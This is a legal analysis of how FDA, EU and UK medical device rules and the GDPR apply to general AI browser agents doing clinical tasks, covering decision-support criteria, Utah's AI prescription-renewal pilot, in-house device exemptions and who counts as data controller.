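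Summaries are less of a problem in the US than in the EU, where opinion on them is divided. A tool that only displays old notes fits paragraph (C). One that selects and condenses them may be analysing the record, but it can still qualify as decision support. FDA's examples of decision support outside the device definition include patient data reports and summaries, and one example uses the record to recommend assessments before a patient goes home. A summarising tool can therefore add some suggestions and still not be a device, as long as the clinician can check the basis for them.

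### The four criteria for decision support

The current guidance is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. To fall outside the device definition under paragraph (E), a software function must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
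2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the input data. A potassium value in the patient's record is medical information, whereas the electrical response from which a laboratory instrument calculates it is a signal. Repeated measurements can form a pattern, and FDA acknowledges a continuum between individual measurements and patterns. It accepts software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids, but not software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a series of blood tests over 24 hours. A browser agent mostly reads finished results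 and written reports, so it will usually meet the first criterion. But many agents work from screenshots, and a clinician could ask one to comment on a heart tracing or scan on the screen. A product sold for that purpose would fail the first criterion.

Software meets FDA's third criterion if it gives a doctor recommendations without replacing or directing the doctor's judgement. For example, software that reads a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments meets the criterion, but software that issues a specific treatment directive does not.

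Two of FDA's examples illustrate the fourth criterion. Both products search a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics and return a ranked list of authorised treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer product is not a device because it gives the clinician the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression product doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest-matching studies, so it is a device.

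A language model could satisfy part of this by quoting the note, the result and the guideline passage behind each suggestion. The clinician can then check the suggestion against those sources without knowing how the model produced it. FDA also recommends a plain description of how the developer built the software, what data it used and how well the software performed in clinical studies. A company that sells a product for one clinical task can supply this, but the vendor of a general agent has probably not run such studies. FDA does let developers use other approaches if they enable the same independent review.

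### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

In January 2026, FDA relaxed its treatment of software that gives one answer. It still holds that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria, FDA will exercise enforcement discretion, as it did with Whoop. FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and past treatment, and software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. In both cases a professional considers the output before anyone acts on it.

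Law firms judged the revision modest. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) described no fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. An analysis in the National Law Review pointed out that FDA does not explain how it will judge that only one option is appropriate. Many patients with high blood pressure could take any of several drugs, so an agent that proposes just one does not clearly qualify. If the agent instead showed a ranked list of three, it could fall outside the device definition. The list is a weak safeguard because a busy doctor may well take the first drug on it.

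FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. FDA may exercise enforcement discretion for software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but software that uses the same data to predict one within the next 24 hours is a device that FDA intends to regulate. FDA previously treated urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion too. It removed most of that wording in January, but the change makes little practical difference because a function must still meet all four criteria.

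FDA's reasoning rests on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software did not prompt them. FDA argues that the bias grows when people have little time to consider other information.

This makes it difficult to keep task 5 outside device law. Paragraph (D) covers the display of test results, but in 2019 FDA stated that functions that generate alarms or prioritise patients, such as ranking intensive care patients by clinical status, involve analysis. So decision support is the only exclusion left. FDA accepts software that flags results outside a range that the laboratory or a professional has set in advance, for instance low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. The clinic's rule of putting every potassium result above 6 mmol/L first is close to that.

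An agent that weighs each result against the patient's history is harder to defend as a non-device. It is meant to find urgent results, and clinicians use its ranking because they lack time to read everything first. FDA treats software as a device if it detects sepsis and alerts a professional, or if it combines ECG reports with blood results to identify a possible heart attack. The error of omission that FDA describes is also the typical failure in task 5.

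### The eight tasks under section 520(o)

The table assumes, as before, that a company sells an agent specifically for each task.

| Task | Exclusion that might apply | Would the product be a device? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Book an appointment | (A) | No |
| 2. Copy details into a referral form | (A) or (C) | No |
| 3. Summarise a record before a visit | (C) or (E) | Probably not, if the clinician can check the summary against the record |
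| 4. Enter codes already stated | (A) or (C) | No |
| 5. Sort results by urgency | (E), for flags based on fixed ranges | Probably, if the agent judges the urgency |
| 6. Draft a letter suggesting a treatment change | (E) | Not if the agent shows options and their basis; otherwise probably |
| 7. Renew or order after approval | (C) for the entry, (E) for any advice | Probably not, if the clinician can review the basis |
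| 8. Renew or order with no review | None | Yes if the agent decides, otherwise arguable |

The US differs most from Great Britain and the EU on task 6. British and EU regulators would treat a product that reads the record and proposes a new drug as a device, even though a clinician reviews the proposal. In the US, that review can exempt the same product from device law, but this depends partly on the format of the proposal. A finished letter that recommends replacing one drug with another gives a single conclusion and may leave out the results behind it. The maker would do better to have the agent show the clinician the alternatives and the evidence first, and write the letter after the clinician has chosen.

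If a function is a device, FDA regulations set its class according to the type of device. Under FDA's 2022 policy, makers of most Class II devices must notify the agency before sale, and Class III devices need its approval. No US rule classifies all medical software as Rule 11 does in the EU, so the maker of a results sorter would look for an existing device type that matches its product.

### When the software places the order

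FDA's decision support guidance gives no example of software that places an order. It does not discuss AI agents or chatbots, and it mentions AI only as one of the methods a developer might have to describe. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the two January guidances as a way to promote AI innovation, but neither addresses AI specifically, as Gonzalez and Newberger noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The arguments about tasks 7 and 8 are therefore inferences from the statute and FDA's reading of it.

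Task 8 fails the third and fourth criteria in paragraph (E), because the agent recommends nothing to anyone and nobody reviews its reasons. Congress used the verbs displaying, analysing, printing, supporting, providing recommendations and enabling review, none of which describes carrying out a treatment decision. Congress also required that a professional be able to review the basis for the recommendation, which assumes that a professional makes the decision. FDA's enforcement discretion for single recommendations does not cover task 8, because it applies only to functions that meet the other criteria.

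The other exclusions fit no better. Congress's examples of administrative functions mostly concern money, schedules, inventory and patient populations, whereas renewing a prescription determines whether one patient keeps taking a drug. Paragraph (C) covers transferring records, the closest listed function to sending an order, but only records that professionals or staff they supervise created, stored, transferred or reviewed. An order that an agent wrote and nobody saw is hard to fit into that description.

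Software that falls outside the exclusions is a device only if it also meets the general definition. A company that sells software for renewing blood pressure drugs without review seems to intend it to treat high blood pressure, which would meet that definition. The company could argue that the software is only clerical. That is a good argument if the prescriber has already authorised several refills and the agent only requests the next one, but a poor one if the authorisation has run out.

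Task 7 has a better defence. If a doctor decides to renew a drug and the agent fills in the order, the agent is doing what a medical assistant might do, and it is using the record system in a way that FDA's 2022 policy permits. FDA also generally exercises enforcement discretion over software that automates simple tasks for health professionals. If the agent suggested the renewal, the suggestion can qualify separately as decision support. Paragraph (E) does not forbid the same product from then carrying out the doctor's decision, and Congress told FDA to consider functions separately.

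The objection is that approval can be nominal. Suppose the agent prepares forty complete renewals and the doctor clicks "approve" on each between appointments. Each prepared order is a specific treatment output on which the doctor primarily relies, which the fourth criterion rules out. The defence of task 7 therefore depends on the approval screen. The doctor can make a decision if the screen shows the drug, the dose, the latest relevant results and anything the agent looked for but could not find, but not if it shows only the patient's name and a button.

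The four criteria test the advice and how well the doctor can check it, but not whether the software then does what the doctor approved. A doctor may carefully approve 5 mg and the agent may still enter 50 mg, or enter the right dose in the wrong patient's record. Such errors could be more common than bad advice for a browser agent, which can misread a menu or click the wrong row. A hospital can reduce the risk by having the doctor sign the order in the record system after the agent has filled it in.

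### One verdict for each function

Congress also addressed products that combine device and non-device functions. Under section 520(o)(2), FDA may not regulate the non-device functions as devices, but it may assess how they affect the device functions. FDA explained its approach in its 2020 guidance, *Multiple Function Device Products*. It applies the same method in the *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire that developers complete separately for each function.

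Judging each function separately suits a general agent better than one verdict on the whole product. A single verdict would either impose device requirements on calendar entries because the same software can rank blood results, or exempt the ranking because most customers use the agent to book travel. Under the separate approach, a vendor that adds a ready-made command for ranking results can face device requirements for that command alone. FDA could still examine the rest of the agent where it affects the ranking, since a good ranking is no use if the agent attaches it to the wrong patient. MDCG's draft guidance in the EU takes a similar view of modules and the interface around them.

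The method assumes that someone has defined the software's functions. The maker of a results sorter has defined sorting as one, but the vendor of a general agent supplies the ability to read pages and click, and the clinic creates the sorting function by typing an instruction. FDA lists general-purpose products among the software it does not consider devices, because their makers do not intend them for diagnosis or treatment. Its examples include audio recording, note-taking, and email or video for talking to patients. On that basis, the clinic's own agent is probably not a device in the US for any of the eight tasks, including ordering with no review. The answer is less certain than in Europe, because FDA's rule on intended use also allows evidence from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

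### Advice given directly to patients

The exclusion for decision support covers only software that advises health professionals. FDA states that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Under its 2022 policy, however, FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against much of this software, such as a symptom checklist that lists possible conditions and advises when to see a professional, or a questionnaire that recommends the right type of facility. It does intend to regulate software that analyses an individual patient's information and gives that patient a specific diagnosis or treatment recommendation, such as software that calculates an insulin dose for someone with diabetes.

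Suppose the clinic lets its agent answer messages from patients. Confirming Tuesday's appointment is administrative, and sending a copy of a blood result only displays it. If a patient asks whether to stop taking ibuprofen and the agent reads the kidney results and answers yes, it has recommended treatment to someone who is not a health care professional. A company that sold an agent for answering such questions would be selling a device that FDA intends to regulate. If the agent instead drafts the reply for a nurse, who checks the results and sends it, the recommendation goes first to a professional, so the exclusion could apply.

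Read literally, FDA's statement about patients would cover any general-purpose chatbot that answered a question about a rash. But the general definition of a device still depends on what the maker intends, so such a chatbot is in a different position from the "AI Doctor" in the blood pressure app.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software does much of what task 8 describes. Under an agreement with the state, the health AI company Doctronic can renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), this is the first state-approved programme in the US that allows an AI system to legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. The system evaluates the patient's responses and renews existing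 prescriptions with no clinician involved in real time, according to the law firm Quarles in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. It cannot write a first prescription.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients, and an automatic procedure escalates cases. The review is a safeguard, but the sample is small. Even if the physicians found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. The sample also averages little more than one patient per drug, so a problem with a particular drug could easily go unnoticed.

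The evidence that helped persuade Utah concerned diagnosis and treatment planning, not prescription renewal. In a study Doctronic released in July 2025, its system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and chose a matching treatment plan in 99% (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Renewing a drug for a patient with a long-term condition requires other skills, such as noticing that a blood test is overdue or that another doctor has since prescribed something that interacts with the drug. Agreement with clinicians also does not show whether patients did well. By May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was considering whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record from an in-person provider (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

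Utah can relax its own rules, but a state agreement does not exempt a company from federal device law. Under the reading of section 520(o) set out above, Doctronic's product could not use the decision support exclusion, because its users are patients and it acts without a professional's review. Unlike the vendor of a general agent, Doctronic also offers its software for this medical use. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told IT Brief UK that the system might still fall under state jurisdiction because it functions as a practitioner by renewing prescriptions. He added that FDA has said it can treat AI as a device when people use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and that the agency could choose to hold off. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported in January that FDA had not ruled on the programme.

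Schiller treats software as a practitioner, but Quarles points out that most state laws are written on the assumption that a licensed human issues each prescription. A clinic in another state that set its browser agent to task 8 would therefore probably break state prescribing law, even if the agent is not a device. It would also lack the Utah pilot's safeguards, such as a fixed list of drugs and physicians who check the first patients. However, its agent could read the patient's whole record, which Utah was still deciding whether to require.

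## When a hospital, clinician or software firm becomes the manufacturer

Doctronic offers its renewal software under its own name and for a medical purpose, so if FDA treats the software as a device, it will know to hold Doctronic responsible. The vendor of the clinic's browser agent has probably not made a device, even if the agent sorts blood results every morning. But the clinician who typed the request, the hospital that wrote the instructions or a firm that sells a finished workflow may have turned the agent into one.

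### Who counts as a manufacturer

In the EU, Article 2(30) of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) defines a manufacturer as a person or organisation that makes a device, or has one made, and markets it under its own name or trade mark. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Cases in which obligations of manufacturers apply to importers, distributors* gives this definition alongside those of importer and distributor.

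Article 16 of the European Union's regulation extends the manufacturer's obligations to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance. A hospital that uses a browser agent to work on blood results has not changed a device's purpose, because the agent was never a device. The question is instead whether the hospital has made a new device out of another kind of product.

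Great Britain's 2002 Regulations address that situation more directly. Their definition of a manufacturer includes a person who takes a ready-made product and assigns it an intended purpose as a device, with a view to placing it on the market under their own name. A firm that sells a general agent as a results sorter fits this definition well, but a hospital that uses its sorter only in-house does not, because it does not plan to place it on the market.

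In the US, device makers generally must register with FDA, and many must notify it before selling a device. 21 CFR 807.65 exempts several groups from registration and, in practice, from notification. One group is licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. Another is makers of general-purpose articles, such as laboratory equipment, if trained people generally know the articles' uses and the makers do not label or promote them for medical use.

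The table applies these rules to four versions of the clinic example. It assumes that the agent sorts results by weighing each one against the patient's history, since sorting by a fixed rule such as "potassium above 6 mmol/L first" would probably not make it a medical device anywhere.

| Version | EU | Great Britain | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician types a one-off request | No manufacturer | No manufacturer | No manufacturer, or an exempt practitioner |
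| The hospital writes standing instructions | The hospital, with reduced duties if it meets Article 5(5) | The hospital makes the device but does not place it on the market | Exempt if a medical practice does it, unclear for a hospital |
| The hospital shares the set-up with another trust | The hospital, with full duties, unless it shares only a written protocol | The hospital, with full duties, with similar doubt about a protocol | The hospital, if it promotes the set-up to others |
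| A software firm sells the workflow | The firm | The firm | The firm |

### A clinician's one-off request

A clinician who asks the agent which results to open first markets nothing, and the sorting instruction disappears when the session ends. MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) says that the EU regulations generally do not cover how a health professional uses a device, and that the in-house rules apply only to health institutions, not individual professionals. British law leads to the same result. In the US, even if FDA thought the clinician had made a device, the practitioner exemption would apply.

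In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) give prompts more weight. They imagine a language model that a company offers to general practitioners for lung cancer referrals in patients aged 40 to 85. One doctor asks it to report on signs of cancer in an X-ray. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and the model answers, so in effect it now covers lung disease in general. They conclude that users help shape the intended use, and that a company cannot define it once at the start and assess the risks on that basis.

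This explains well why such models are hard to supervise, but it does not make the doctor a manufacturer. Under the MDR, a device's intended purpose still comes from the manufacturer's own materials. The company behind the lung cancer tool also stated a purpose and must monitor departures from it, whereas the vendor of a general agent has stated no medical purpose, so a prompt cannot depart from one.

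It is harder to say when a request stops being a one-off. A clinician may save the prompt and run it every morning, and colleagues may copy it until the whole clinic sorts results that way. MDCG's distinction sets no number of users at which individual habits become the institution's practice. A head of department who puts the prompt in the induction pack has probably acted for the hospital. If managers know about the habit but say nothing, the hospital can argue that it has given the agent no purpose. This creates a poor incentive, because a hospital takes on more legal duties by writing the practice down and checking it than by ignoring it.

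### The hospital's standing instructions

MDCG's treatment of products sold for research use only is the closest guide to how the MDR applies when a hospital formally adopts the agent. Those products are outside the MDR, much as a general agent is. If a health institution gives one a medical purpose for use on its own patients, MDCG applies Article 5(5), the exemption for devices that health institutions make and use themselves. MDCG also counts making a device from "another type of product" as manufacturing. A hospital that instructs a general agent to rank each morning's results by urgency, using the patients' notes, has probably made an in-house device.

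The hospital could reply that it has written a page of English, not software. MDCG does not treat a written procedure for making or using an in-house device as a device, even in digital form. But a procedure normally tells staff what to do and leaves the judgement to them. Here the agent reads the page, weighs the results and produces the ranking. The page and the agent together do what a commercial results sorter does, so the better view is that the combination is the device.

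Article 5(5) exempts the hospital from CE marking and notified body review, but several of its conditions are difficult to meet with an agent that the hospital cannot inspect or keep at a fixed version.

| Condition | What the hospital must do | Difficulty with a general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and performance | Meet the relevant requirements in Annex I, manage risks, and evaluate critical changes | The vendor may replace the model after the hospital has tested it |
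| No transfer | Keep the device within one legal entity | Little, since MDCG allows remote use of software |
| Quality system | Run documented procedures for making and using the device | The vendor may not accept audits or announce changes |
| No equivalent on the market | Justify why no CE-marked device meets the patients' needs | A certified results sorter may already exist |
| Documentation | Describe the design, the manufacturing process and performance in enough detail for a regulator to check | The hospital can describe its instructions but not the model |
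| Consistent manufacture | Ensure that the device always matches the documentation | An update can change the agent overnight |
| Public declaration | Publish the device's identity and purpose, and justify any requirement it does not fully meet | The hospital has to disclose the gaps |
| Review of experience | Learn from clinical use and correct faults | The hospital can rewrite its instructions but not the model |

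The hospital could fail the condition about equivalent devices before anyone examines the model. It has to search the market first, and MDCG excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for economic reasons, so the agent's lower cost than the certified sorter is not a justification. The hospital might instead argue, for example, that the certified product covers only adults while its own patients are children.

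If the hospital passes that test, being unable to inspect the model probably doesn't disqualify it. MDCG guidance lets hospitals build in-house devices from research-only components, as long as the finished device complies. A hospital could test the whole device without inspecting the model by running its sorter on last year's results, where it knows which patients turned out to need urgent care, and measuring how often the agent ranked them near the top.

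Being unable to freeze the agent is worse, because the test measured only how last month's version performed. A hospital could negotiate a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. A clinic that signed up online on standard terms will usually have neither. Article 5(5) therefore looks workable for a large hospital with a technical team and some bargaining power, but nearly unworkable for a small clinic.

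A sorter that reads only laboratory results would probably fall under the EU regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which has its own Article 5(5). That article requires the hospital's laboratory to comply with EN ISO 15189, a laboratory quality standard, or with applicable national rules. An outpatient clinic is not a laboratory, so it would probably need the hospital's laboratory to take charge of the sorter.

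According to MDCG, the in-house exemption also does not cover medical apps that patients can use outside the institution. If the hospital used the agent to advise patients at home about their medicines, it could not rely on Article 5(5).

Great Britain has a much looser rule. For general medical devices, the 2002 Regulations contain no list of conditions like the one in Article 5(5). The MHRA has traditionally taken the view that a hospital does not place a device on the market if it makes the device and uses it only on its own patients within the same legal entity. The hospital does not have to show that no equivalent device exists, publish a declaration, or be able to inspect or freeze the agent. In England it still has to assess the hazards under the NHS standard DCB0160, which becomes the main safeguard. In Northern Ireland, Article 5(5) applies.

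The American exemption depends on who makes the device and for whom. Under FDA's 2022 policy on software functions, for example, a doctor who creates an app for recording heart signals can give it to patients, and let colleagues in the same group practice do so, without becoming a manufacturer. A practice whose doctors write their own sorting instructions seems to be in the same position. The exemption is harder to apply to a hospital, because it names licensed practitioners, and a hospital is a corporation whose IT department may write the instructions. The exemption does not require practitioners to understand the device's components or keep them stable, so, as in Great Britain, the vendor's updates do not affect the legal position.

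### Sharing the set-up with another trust

In the EU, a hospital loses the in-house exemption for a device when it transfers that device to another legal entity. Under MDCG guidance, several hospitals can form one entity if they share an organiser and a quality system, and one hospital can contain several entities. In Northern Ireland, where the EU rule applies, a trust that transferred the sorter to a neighbouring trust would normally lose the exemption, because separate trusts are normally separate entities.

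If the first trust sends the second a document describing its instructions, it can argue that it has shared only a protocol, which MDCG does not treat as a device. The second trust then sets up its own agent and becomes the maker of an in-house device, with its own tests, justification and declaration. But if the first trust gives the second access to the configured agent, or a file that the agent loads and runs, it comes much closer to transferring a working sorter.

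A prompt shared as a document may contain the same words as one shared as a file. A laboratory that receives a written test procedure still has skilled work to do, such as mixing reagents and checking that the test works, but a trust that receives a prompt can paste it into the agent and have a ranked list within a minute. The argument that a prompt is only a protocol is therefore weaker than it sounds, and a cautious trust would not rely on it.

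The EU may soon let hospitals transfer in-house devices to one another. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would allow this where public health, patient health or patient safety justifies it. BioMed Alliance (2026), which speaks for medical societies, welcomes the change and expressly includes software. Wording in amendments from EANM (2026), the nuclear medicine association, would require both hospitals to ensure traceability. For a browser agent, that should mean recording which model version ranked the results on a given day, and the vendor may not disclose that.

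The Commission would also give hospitals a long transition period when an equivalent device reaches the market, and EANM's document includes a ten-year limit. For in-house diagnostics, the Commission would drop the condition that no equivalent exists. A hospital could then keep using a sorter that reads only blood results indefinitely, even if a certified equivalent were available, but a sorter that also reads clinic letters could face the ten-year limit.

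None of this is law yet. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that the European Parliament's health committee had adopted its position. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected adoption date and says the reform will apply in Northern Ireland.

In Great Britain, supplying a device free of charge can still place it on the market. A trust that gave its working sorter to another trust would probably become a manufacturer with full duties, and a sorter that ranked results by the likelihood of sepsis would probably need an approved body's certificate. In the US, the doctor in FDA's heart app example becomes a manufacturer by distributing the app and promoting it for general use by other physicians. A hospital that presented its sorter at a conference and offered copies to the audience would be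 doing the same.

### A firm that sells a clinical workflow

A software firm that builds a results sorter on the general agent and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer in all three systems, provided that the sorting function counts as a device. In the EU, the firm also takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act if the sorter is high-risk.

The agent's vendor does not become a manufacturer just because the firm used its product. The June 2025 revision of MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) gives the example of an extension that adds dementia detection to a voice recording system sold for non-medical purposes. The extension is medical device software, but the recording system remains an ordinary product. By the same reasoning, the firm's sorter can be a device while the agent is not. The vendor's position would change if it advertised the sorter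 as a feature of its agent.

The comparison is weaker on which component does the medical work. A voice recorder captures sound, and the extension looks for signs of dementia. The firm's sorter may be a few pages of instructions, in which case the general model does the medical work. MDCG expects a module's manufacturer to assess the non-medical functions that the module needs, so the firm cannot exclude the agent from its evidence by calling it a separate product. It has to test the two together and retest them when the vendor changes the model.

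The firm has the same difficulty with inspection as the hospital, but no exemption to reduce it. The European Commission's proposal would clarify how manufacturers that have another company design and make their devices get access to that company's part of the technical documentation. That suits a firm whose supplier builds the device to order, but a general AI company has no such relationship with most of its customers and may decline to share anything. Manufacturers can still get a device that contains a general model certified. One example is Prof Valmed, a search tool built on one of OpenAI's models.

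In the US, if FDA ever treated the agent itself as a device, the vendor could claim the exemption for general-purpose articles. A vendor that makes no medical claims meets the condition on labelling and promotion. The other condition, that trained people generally know the article's uses, is harder to meet. A laboratory technician knows what a centrifuge does and when it is unsuitable, but nobody yet knows a browser agent well enough to say when it will rank a dangerous result too low, and whatever people learn may not hold after the next update.

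### X-on's Workflow Agent

X-on Health, which supplies British GP surgeries, accepted the role of manufacturer for a related product, Workflow Agent. This voice agent asks patients about their symptoms and history, transcribes their answers and writes a summary for the surgery. X-on Health's *Key Workflow Agent information* lists it as a Class I device under the 2002 Regulations and gives its MHRA reference number. The page also states that it does not diagnose, recommend treatment or make triage decisions.

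X-on Health certified its workflow agent as a Class I medical device without an outside audit before sale. X-on's *Self-certified Class I Medical Device Workflow Agent* attributes the classification to NHS guidelines on generative AI for summarising and to MHRA guidance on software. The status covers only this product. Registration in Class I is therefore evidence that X-on accepts legal responsibility, but not that a regulator has tested the summaries.

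The MHRA has since weakened part of the reasoning. Its July 2026 guidance excludes scribes that only summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. The Workflow Agent, however, conducts the conversation itself. A doctor can check a scribe's summary against their own memory of the consultation, but staff who read the Workflow Agent's summary never heard the patient and can only compare it with the full transcript. X-on therefore has some reason to keep the registration, though a company in its position could now argue that it no longer needs one.

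The registration has practical value for a surgery. X-on Health warns that summaries may contain errors and that staff must review them before making clinical decisions. It also discloses that the agent tells patients with urgent symptoms to call the emergency services but does not alert anyone if they continue anyway. This disclosure lets a surgery plan around the weakness. A surgery that instructed a general agent to question patients would have to discover such weaknesses itself.

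### Off-label use when there is no label

The EU largely leaves off-label use by individual professionals, meaning use outside a device's intended purpose, to national law. If a hospital changes the purpose of a CE-marked device for its own use, the MDCG applies Article 5(5). US law protects a practitioner's freedom to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a genuine relationship with a patient.

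Using a general agent to sort test results is not off-label in this sense, because the agent has no medical label to depart from. When a device is used off-label, the clinician can read what the manufacturer tested and judge how far the new use strays from it. The MDR also requires the manufacturer to monitor off-label use after sale and investigate whether the risks are still acceptable, as Onitiu and colleagues point out. The vendor of a general agent has no such duty under device law, so a hospital's report of a badly ranked result may go no further than customer support.

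Responsibility therefore falls mainly on those who chose to use the agent for clinical work. A clinician who asks it a one-off question is still answerable to patients and the professional regulator for relying on the reply, as they would be for relying on advice from an untested website. The hospital is responsible for the login it granted, the supervision it arranged and, generally, the negligence of its employees. The vendor may still face a claim if the agent was defective, though its contract with the hospital may limit what the hospital can recover.

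Once a hospital has adopted standing instructions, a patient harmed by a bad ranking can blame the hospital's design as well as a clinician's judgement. If a firm sold the sorter, "off-label" has its ordinary meaning. Suppose the firm tested its sorter on adults. An individual doctor who uses it on children is using a device off-label and is responsible for that choice under national law. If a children's ward in the EU adopts it as hospital policy, the hospital has changed the device's purpose and needs to meet the conditions of Article 5(5). The firm remains responsible for the product it offered for adults.

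## Who is the data controller when an agent works in patient records

Data protection law applies to a browser agent from the moment it logs in to a patient record, whether or not it is a medical device. The main statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). After Brexit, the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR, which is still similar. Both put most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer on the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf.

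A company's role under device law does not determine its role under data protection law. A firm that sells a results sorter is its manufacturer, but it may never handle patient data if hospitals run the sorter on their own computers. A hospital that buys the sorter is a controller but not a manufacturer.

### How the GDPR assigns the roles

Under Article 4(7), a controller is a person or body that, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. Under Article 4(8), a processor processes the data on the controller's behalf. Organisations that determine purposes and means together are joint controllers under Article 26. They must agree on who does what, such as who answers patients' requests, but a patient can enforce their rights against any of them. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines purposes and means itself counts as a controller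 for that processing.

The leading interpretation is *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators. Under the guidelines, the roles depend on who actually makes the decisions. A contract that calls the vendor a processor is useful evidence, but the vendor is not a processor if it decides for itself what happens to the data.

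A processor can still make some decisions. The EDPB distinguishes essential means, such as which data to process, whose data, for how long and who may see them, from non-essential means, such as the choice of software and the details of security. It says essential means are "traditionally and inherently reserved to the controller" (quoted in the National Law Review). In the clinic, the hospital should therefore decide that the agent may read the records of Tuesday's patients and how long its logs are kept, while the vendor can choose how to encrypt them. The hospital can approve a vendor's standard product instead of designing the service itself, provided that it knows how the product handles data and makes the final decision to use it.

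### Three court rulings on joint control

The CJEU developed the idea of joint control in three cases under the 1995 data protection directive, and the GDPR kept that directive's definition of a controller.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, 2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. The court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, even though it never saw the personal data, because it had created the page and chosen criteria for the statistics. The court added that joint controllers need not share responsibility equally, and that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller.

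*Jehovah's Witnesses* (C-25/17, 2018) concerned notes that members took about people they visited while preaching door to door. The court held that the religious community could be a joint controller with its members because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. This required neither that the community have access to the notes nor proof that it had given members written instructions about them.

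In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), an online clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

A hospital can be a controller even if it never opens the agent's logs, and a vendor can be one even if its staff never look at patient data. A company's role can also differ between stages of the same activity. When an agent books an appointment, one company may be a processor for the booking and a controller for a copy of the screen that it keeps to improve its product.

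The table applies these rules to four ways an agent might reach the clinic's records.

| Set-up | Hospital | Vendor | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital contract, no training on its data | Controller | Processor | Who controls data that the vendor keeps to detect misuse |
| Hospital contract, vendor reuses data for its own ends | Controller for patient care, possibly joint controller for sending the data | Processor for the tasks, controller for the reuse | Whether the hospital shares responsibility for the reuse |
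| Clinician's personal account | Probably controller for the clinical work | Controller for its own uses | Whether the clinician is a controller too |
| Patient's own agent | Controller for its own record system | Probably controller | Whether the vendor could be acting only for the patient |

### A hospital contract that forbids training

The simplest arrangement is a business contract in which the vendor promises not to train its models on the hospital's data. The hospital is the controller, because it decides that the agent will work on its patients' records and why, and the vendor is a processor. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish regulator AEPD, treats agents in general as a means of processing. In the AEPD's view, a company that provides an agent as a service is a processor to the extent that it handles the customer's personal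 data.

The vendor will usually handle a lot of patient data, since the model receives every page the agent opens, and booking one appointment may show it the names of everyone else in that morning's clinic. If the vendor's servers are outside the EU or the UK, the rules on international transfers apply too. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids most of these problems, because no outside company receives the pages.

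Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor follows the controller's documented instructions, keeps the data secure and confidential, gets permission to use subcontractors, allows audits, and deletes or returns the data when the service ends. A clinic that signs up online has to check that the standard terms contain all this, and the EDPB does not accept a vendor's greater bargaining power as an excuse for terms that don't meet these requirements.

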